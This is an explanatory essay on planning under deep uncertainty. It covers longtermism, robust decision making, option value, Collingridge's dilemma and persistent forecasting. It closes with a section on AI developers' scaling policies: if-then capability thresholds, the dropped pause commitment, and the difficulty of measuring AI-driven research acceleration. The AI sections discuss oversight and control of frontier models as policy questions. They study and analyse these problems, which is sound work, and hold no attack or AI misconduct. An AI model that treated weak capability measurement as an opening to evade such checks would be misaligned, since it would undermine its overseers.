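In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that long-run effects sometimes matter most but argues that such cases are rare. He looks for options whose expected long-run benefits exceed the short-run effects of any alternative. Harris's summary of the argument for the Global Priorities Institute lists three reasons why there may be few such options.

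The effects of most acts may fade quickly, and those that last may be so hard to predict that their possible benefits and harms cancel in expectation. People may also be unaware of the best option open to them. A person in 1700 could have saved many future lives by telling others to wash their hands before delivering babies, but someone who had never thought of this could not choose to do it.

Thorstad's conclusion fits most decisions. A choice between two bus routes, for example, is unlikely to have any predictable effect in a thousand years. Long-run planning can still be worthwhile, because a government needs only a few good options. Thorstad accepts that there have been some, such as the search for large asteroids that might hit the Earth.

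Asteroid searches are a good example because an extinct species doesn't come back, whereas a law can lapse and a successor can reverse a policy. Tarsney thinks it is safe to assume that replacements for human civilisation would arise no more than once in a million years.

The benefit of *preventing* extinction is less durable, because people who survive one danger may die from the next. The astronomer Martin Rees once gave humanity an even chance of surviving the following century. If that risk stayed constant, it would be about 0.69% a year, and averting one catastrophe would extend humanity's survival by about 144 years on average. Averting it would be worth far more if the risk later became very low. Anyone who thinks that risk is high now and that survival would bring great benefits must therefore also expect the risk to fall, and Thorstad has argued against that expectation too.

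### Planning across a threshold

Crossing a capability threshold could erase many effects at once instead of at a steady yearly rate. For instance, it might make today's laws, companies and skills irrelevant within a few years.

Suppose that a threshold is 20 years away and that a policy produces one unit of benefit a year until then. There is a 99% chance that the threshold erases the policy's effects. If they survive, the policy continues to produce one unit a year, with a one-in-a-million chance each year that its effects are erased. The expected benefit is then 20 units before the threshold and 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units after it, so nearly all the expected benefit comes after the threshold despite the 99% chance of erasure.

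That calculation assumes that any surviving effects will be good. The table shows what happens if they could be equally large but harmful.

| What the planner knows about the surviving effects | Expected value of the policy |
|---|---|
| They will be good | 10,020 |
| They are as likely to be good as bad | 20 |
| The chance that they will be good is somewhere from 40% to 60% | −1,980 to +2,020 |

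Total unpredictability corresponds to the second or third row. In the second, the planner should ignore everything beyond the threshold and choose based on the first 20 years. In the third, even the first 20 years don't determine which plan to choose. In both, what lies beyond the threshold gives no reason to choose one plan over another, the consequence Bostrom pointed out to Vinge in 1998.

A planner can sometimes choose between plans without knowing which future will happen, or even having a precise probability for any of them. Suppose that one plan produces 10 units of benefit in one possible future and nothing in any other, while a second plan produces 6 units in every future. A planner who can say only that the first future has a probability between 10% and 50% should choose the second plan, because the first plan's expected benefit is between 1 and 5 units.

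Preventing a deadly pandemic before the threshold is more like the second plan, because people have to be alive to benefit from any of the futures beyond it. Training people to use a particular computer system is more like the first. But the comparison assumes that survival is good in all of those futures, or at least good enough in most of them to outweigh the rest. A planner who thinks that some futures would be much worse than extinction has to judge how likely those futures are, and may again face the case in the third row of the table.

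## How to plan when forecasts cannot be trusted

Comparing plans across possible futures is most useful under deep uncertainty, when the people involved cannot agree on how the world works or how likely each future is. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water supply, energy and coastal protection as areas where such disagreement is common. Plans that extend beyond a capability threshold face at least as much disagreement.

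### Testing plans instead of predicting

In April 1982, a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had just occupied. Some RAND analysts who distrusted the corporation's computer models of combat challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers knew what forces each side had but declined, saying the models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

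Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND later developed a method called robust decision making. Its users run a model many times under different assumptions to find out where a plan fails. Lempert (2025) explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions. A robust plan does well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is not the best plan in any of them. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents the method as a cycle, roughly as follows.

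1. The people with a stake in the decision state their goals, list candidate plans and list what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that make each plan miss its goals. For a city's water supply, these might be a dry decade combined with fast population growth.
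4. Everyone weighs the plans against each other, and considers how likely the bad conditions would have to be before another plan became the better choice.
5. They revise the plans to deal with the failures and run the simulations again, until they find a plan they can accept.

The revised plan often includes signposts, which are measurable conditions to watch, and actions to take only if those conditions occur. Napa Watersheds' *Iterative Steps of Robust Decision Making* explains that a water agency that does not defer some investments in this way may pay for a new supply it turns out not to need.

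### The Colorado River

Negotiators for seven American states divided up the Colorado River in 1922, after a run of unusually wet years. They allotted 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep), and a 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. Since 2000 the river has averaged a little over 12 million a year. A longer record would only partly have solved the problem, because water conditions seem to be moving away from those of the recent past, as Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues (2019) point out in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*.

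In 2012, Groves and another RAND analyst, Jordan Fischbach, helped the US Bureau of Reclamation study the river basin's next 50 years, according to Scientia (2018). The analysts worked out the best set of investments for each of many futures. The plan would begin with the investments that appeared in most of these sets and delay the others until it became clearer which future was arriving. The states therefore had to agree only on which projects they would want in nearly any case, not on how much water the river would carry in 2060. The following year, the Bureau and its partners set up working groups on saving water in cities and on farms.

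The river also shows that a signpost can work even when the planned response is too small. Under rules adopted in 2007, Arizona and Nevada receive less water if the Bureau projects that the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, will start the next year below 1,075 feet. The Bureau declared the first such shortage in August 2021, with no need to argue about whether the lake was low. But the largest cut in the rules was 500,000 acre-feet a year, and in June 2022 the Bureau told the states to cut their use by another 2 to 4 million acre-feet.

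### A fixed plan and a staged plan

Suppose a water agency can build a full-size desalination plant now (the fixed plan) or a small one that it can enlarge later (the staged plan). The table gives the value of each plan in three futures.

| | Dry | Average | Wet | Expected value if the chances are 80%, 10% and 10% | Expected value if all are equally likely | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
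| Fixed plan | 10 | 2 | −8 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Staged plan | 6 | 4 | 0 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 4 |

An agency that trusts the forecast of an 80% chance of a dry future should choose the fixed plan. With equal chances, the staged plan is better.

The last column uses no probabilities. A plan's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best plan for that future. In the wet future, the fixed plan loses 8 while the staged plan breaks even, so the fixed plan's regret is 8. The staged plan's greatest regret is 4, in the dry future. The minimax regret rule is to choose the plan whose greatest regret is smallest, which here is the staged plan.

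The agency can also calculate how likely a dry future must be for the fixed plan to have the higher expected value. If the average and wet futures are equally likely, the chance of a dry future must be above 5/9, or about 56%. Two engineers who put that chance at 60% and 90% can therefore agree on the fixed plan without resolving their disagreement.

Now suppose the agency adds a signpost to the staged plan, and will enlarge the plant as soon as its groundwater falls below a set level. If this raises the plan's value in the dry future from 6 to 8, its greatest regret falls to 2. Its expected value under the 80% forecast is 6.8, only 0.6 less than the fixed plan's, and the agency gives up that 0.6 to insure against the forecast being wrong. The signpost works only if the groundwater falls below the set level early enough for the agency to enlarge the plant before the extra water is needed.

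### Timid plans and hidden probabilities

Critics can object that robust plans are too cautious. If the 80% forecast is right and the agency faces 100 similar, independent choices, the fixed plan will yield about 740 in total and the original staged plan about 520.

The objection is strongest against a rule based only on the worst case. Building nothing is worth 0 in every future, and by that rule it is as good as the staged plan. Minimax regret also counts missed opportunities. Building nothing has a regret of 10 in the dry future, which makes it the worst of the three choices.

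A second objection is that choosing the futures introduces probabilities. Suppose an analyst splits the dry future into three versions with the same values as before. Treating the resulting five futures as equally likely gives the fixed plan an average of 4.8 and the staged plan 4.4. The ranking has reversed, although nobody has learned anything about the climate.

Minimax regret resists that trick, but adding an option it would not choose can change which plan it picks. For example, none of the rules in the table would choose a giant plant worth 16 in the dry future and −30 in the other two. Yet adding it raises the staged plan's greatest regret from 4 to 10 and leaves the fixed plan's at 8, so minimax regret switches to the fixed plan.

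Defenders of robust decision making can reply that they use the simulated futures to find ways a plan can fail, not to let a formula make the decision. Three copies of the same dry future reveal no more failures than one. The agency considers probabilities explicitly at the end, when it judges whether the chance of a dry future is above 56%.

That answers the complaint about counting futures, but it does not help with futures that are missing altogether. An early RAND study compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies as ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions. To avoid picking futures by hand, the analysts had a computer vary 30 uncertain inputs and search for the most diverse set of futures. It produced 1,611 futures, whose mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. A combination of taxes and subsidies was the most robust policy.

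But the analysts also required every future to fit the economic history of the previous 50 years, and they assumed that no technology would spread faster than any had before. Those limits are sensible for studying solar panels, but they would exclude Good's intelligence explosion and any new growth mode of the kind Hanson described. A planner who wants to test a plan beyond a capability threshold has to relax these limits, with little evidence about what should replace them.

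### What waiting is worth

Part of the staged plan's appeal is that it postpones an irreversible choice. Suppose that a reservoir costs 100 and that the money can't be recovered. The reservoir will be worth 180 if the region becomes drier and 40 if it does not, and the two are equally likely. Building now has an expected value of

0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 40 − 100 = 10.

If the agency waits until it knows, it will build only in the drier case, and the expected value is

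0.5 × (180 − 100) = 40.

The difference of 30 is the option value of waiting, if we ignore any water the reservoir would have supplied in the meantime. Waiting has this value because the choice to build is irreversible. An agency that could return an unwanted reservoir for a full refund would lose nothing by building at once. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing wild land.

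Waiting can also be irreversible. If there is a probability q that somebody else will build on the site in the meantime, waiting is worth only 40 × (1 − q), so the agency should build now if q is above 75%. If cases in an epidemic double every three days, a health department that waits two weeks for better data will face about 25 times as many cases.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives reasons of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Even if a company releases a delayed model a month later, a patient who died in the meantime cannot benefit from any treatment it helps find. These reasons are stronger against a long halt by one country than against a short delay that everyone observes. Amodei does want AI developers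 to slow down enough to proceed safely.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A new technology becomes harder to control while people wait for information about it. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change the technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

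His examples include the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Decades later, people understood what cars did to the air and to cities, but by then whole suburbs depended on them.

The dilemma is a tendency, and some technologies are exceptions. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, and scientists warned in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them and later phased them out. This was easier because manufacturers could develop substitutes that did the same job.

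Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can detect quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. On this view, ten small power stations may be a better choice than one giant one, even if they cost somewhat more, because the owner can stop building after the third.

### Persistent forecasting

To detect a mistake quickly, someone has to keep looking. Two offices of the US Department of Defense, worried about being surprised by new technologies, asked the National Academies how to design a system for forecasting them. In response, the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommended replacing the single finished forecast with one that people update continually.

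The committee reasoned that an ordinary forecast soon goes out of date because it can't include anything that happens after it is finished. Forecasts based on past data also tend to show gradual improvement, so they are worst at predicting the sudden changes that matter most. The committee wanted a permanent system that would follow several possible futures at once and watch for signs of each. For example, forecasters could work out in advance how expensive petrol and how good batteries would have to be for a switch away from petrol cars, and then monitor both.

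The system would take forecasts from the public as well as from experts, because experts may miss solutions from neighbouring fields. It would seek out young researchers, whom forecasters often overlook in favour of established names. It would also keep old forecasts so that people could find out which methods had worked.

The committee judged a forecast by whether it led to better decisions than people would have made without it, and did not require it to be accurate. This is the right standard for a planner, but it is hard to apply because nobody sees what people would have decided without the forecast.

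Searching for warning signs is also hard. In a data set of a million items, a computer would need about a trillion calculations to check every pair for a connection, and about 10¹⁸ to check every group of three. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which data matter, and may leave out the sign of a development that nobody has thought of.

Frequent updating also does not correct a method that is wrong in the same direction each time. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel was still underestimating AI progress in spring 2026.

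### Signposts for AI

AI companies have tried to plan with signposts. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as "if-then": if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not get adequate safeguards ready in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

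The first part of this worked. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including programs that block dangerous requests and answers. But the company found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

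AI capabilities relevant to AI research are harder to measure than Lake Mead's water level, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that measuring them was getting harder. One reason is expense. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists do each task to establish how long it takes would require 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

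Fast progress makes imprecise measurement more serious. Suppose a company needs a year to build a safeguard, and the capability it guards against is doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported for time horizons. The capability will grow about tenfold in that year, so the company has to start when the capability is at a tenth of the dangerous level. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers about 13 months of progress at that rate, so a company using such an estimate could start a year too late without knowing it.

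On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the least careful companies would set the pace if one company paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told *Time* such commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

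In the February policy, Anthropic still promised a delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and it needs time to do the same. It made no such promise if a less careful competitor is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to hurry.

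Changing a plan as circumstances change is normally a strength, and robust decision making encourages it. But a promise to pause influences competitors and governments only if they expect the company to keep it even when doing so puts the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions of the policy between April and July.

One of the policy's thresholds concerns the speed of AI research. In the February version, Anthropic would reach it when a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Later wording covers cases in which Anthropic observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe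 from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the unpublished version of Anthropic's report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold of 2 had not been crossed, but no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

On 6 November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner traces the change through three versions of the filing. The second version added an admission that Anthropic had previously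 noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

Relying on expectations is reasonable because the research behind a new model is finished before anyone can test the model, so evidence arrives late. But planners use signposts to avoid having to trust forecasts, and this signpost now depends on one. Anthropic kept METR from publishing evidence that included forecasts of how future models would perform.

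On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently pause without having promised to, though competitors had no commitment to match. The same day, Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself and independent evaluators inside AI companies. A law that applied to every developer would remove the competitive reason for abandoning a pause. Regulators would still have to decide when a developer had reached the limit, using measurements that Anthropic and METR already find hard to interpret, even with far more access than the public has.
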